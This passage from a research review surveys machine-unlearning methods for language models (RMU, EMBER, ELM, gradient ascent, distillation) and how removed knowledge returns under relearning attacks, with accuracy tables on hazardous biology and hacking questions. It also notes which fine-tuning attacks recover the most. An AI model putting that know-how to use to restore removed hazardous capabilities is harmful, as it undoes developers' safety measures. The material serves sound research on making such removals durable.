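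The result depended on the kind of fact. When Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays and then removed them, recovery stayed high after RMU but was below 35% after the other two methods, little better than guessing. Tests that use recently taught facts may therefore make a removal method look more durable than it is.

In another test, they made sure the facts remained in the model. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of those birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%. Fine-tuning on some of them brought accuracy on the other hidden ones back to 83%.

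### Editing the embeddings too

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue that removed knowledge returns partly because most removal methods do not target the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. Their method, EMBER, splits these embeddings into shared features and subtracts those related to the unwanted subject. It changes the embeddings of at most 174 tokens on Llama.

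They tested it on 18 subjects, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War. After removal, they fine-tuned each model on a few paragraphs about the subject and asked it multiple-choice questions. CRISP is another fine-tuning method, and SNMF edits the weights directly. The table shows accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 84.4% before any edit.

| Method | After removal | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
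| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU had about the same accuracy with and without EMBER before relearning, but very different accuracy afterwards, so accuracy straight after an edit does not reliably predict how long the edit will last. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, adding EMBER to RMU reduced accuracy after relearning from 56% to 47%.

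It is less clear that EMBER works by removing information. When Suslik and colleagues edited only the embeddings, EMBER lowered accuracy on Llama to 45.8%. Replacing the same embeddings with the average embedding, which deletes everything specific to those tokens, only lowered it to 69.6%. EMBER often subtracts more than the whole unwanted feature, so it may partly work by pushing the model towards wrong answers.

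### Why suppressed behaviour can return

Ordinary fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour long before it changes the representations behind that behaviour. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The omitted rules had made up half of the models' output, but the models soon hardly used them. They could still interpret those rules in a text, however, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

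Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to how weight changes add up. The pressure to stop using the deleted rules pushes the weights in one direction, so after t steps at learning rate η they have moved a distance proportional to ηt. The representations decay through random fluctuations between batches, which partly cancel and move the weights only about η√t. With a learning rate ten times lower, the behaviour should therefore take 10 times as many steps to change, and the representations 100 times as many to decay. Their experiments at three learning rates fit these predictions.

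They found a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. The model recovered French immediately if training on it resumed before this deterioration, but relearning was much harder afterwards. In two larger models for writing code, the representations outlasted the behaviour only in some cases.

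Further training can also make a removal more permanent if it continues long enough without the unwanted material. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, sped up the loss of the representations in the artificial grammar, while a penalty for moving away from the original weights slowed or prevented this loss.

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), Kodama, Cohen and colleagues found that removed knowledge can return even when the new training data don't include it. They trained two-layer networks to recognise several logical clauses, each a combination of inputs that must all be true, then removed one clause using each of three methods. Gradient ascent raises the loss on examples of the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network on the clause and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original network's weights.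 Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. The table shows the median number of passes through the new training data before the network again recognised 80% of the clause's examples, up to a limit of 60.

| Removal method | Trained on removed clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never) |
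| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% of runs never) |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

The measure doesn't count false alarms, so a network that had just become more likely to answer "yes" in general could also pass. But the weights support the claim that old knowledge returned. Gradient ascent and the task vector had barely changed the weights that encoded the clause, and retraining moved them almost straight back toward their original values. The distilled networks had learned quite different weights.

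This suggests a drawback of minimal edits such as LEACE. If a developer merges such an edit into the weights, the edited model may stay close to a model in which the concept is intact, and a little training on something else might restore the concept. Kodama and colleagues did not test LEACE, and their networks were tiny, so this remains a conjecture.

### Matching output distributions

Instead of specifying what the activations should look like, a developer can specify what the model should write. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, do this with a method called ELM. They run the original model on text about the unwanted subject with two different introductions, one presenting the author as an expert and the other as a novice. The edited model should then give each next token a probability proportional to

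p(token) × (p(token | novice) / p(token | expert))^η

where p(token) is the original probability without an introduction and η sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 60% under the original model, 80% for an expert and 40% for a novice, and one wrong token has the rest. With η = 1, the correct token gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.3 and the wrong one 0.4 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.2, so the target probability of the correct token is 0.3/1.5 = 20%. Gandikota and colleagues used η = 500, which makes that probability almost zero.

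They trained small additions to a few early layers to match these probabilities, while keeping the original probabilities on other text. On Zephyr-7B, ELM lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. RMU lowered it to 30.5%. The main difference was that ELM's answers about the removed subject were more fluent, with a perplexity of 10.9 compared with 24.8 for RMU's.

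ELM doesn't require group means or covariances to match, but linear probes for the answers to the hazardous questions still scored close to chance at every layer. Probes also scored close to chance after RMU, so a failed probe doesn't rule out later recovery. A linear probe can detect only what is in the activations while the model processes a question, but fine-tuning can also bring out knowledge that the weights hold and the model no longer retrieves.

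Gandikota and colleagues also fine-tuned the ELM model on the text they had used for the removal. Accuracy rose from 29.7% to 42.2% on the biology questions and from 27.2% to 29.4% on the hacking questions, where the original model had scored 44.3%. The fine-tuned model regained about a third of the lost accuracy in biology and an eighth in hacking.

ELM's removal looks much more durable than what Deeb and Roger found for RMU, but the attacks were different. Deeb and Roger trained on multiple-choice questions because they had found that this recovered more than training on plain text. They also tried several learning rates and kept the best. Gandikota and colleagues trained on plain text and did not report the same attack on RMU. A stronger attack might recover more from ELM.
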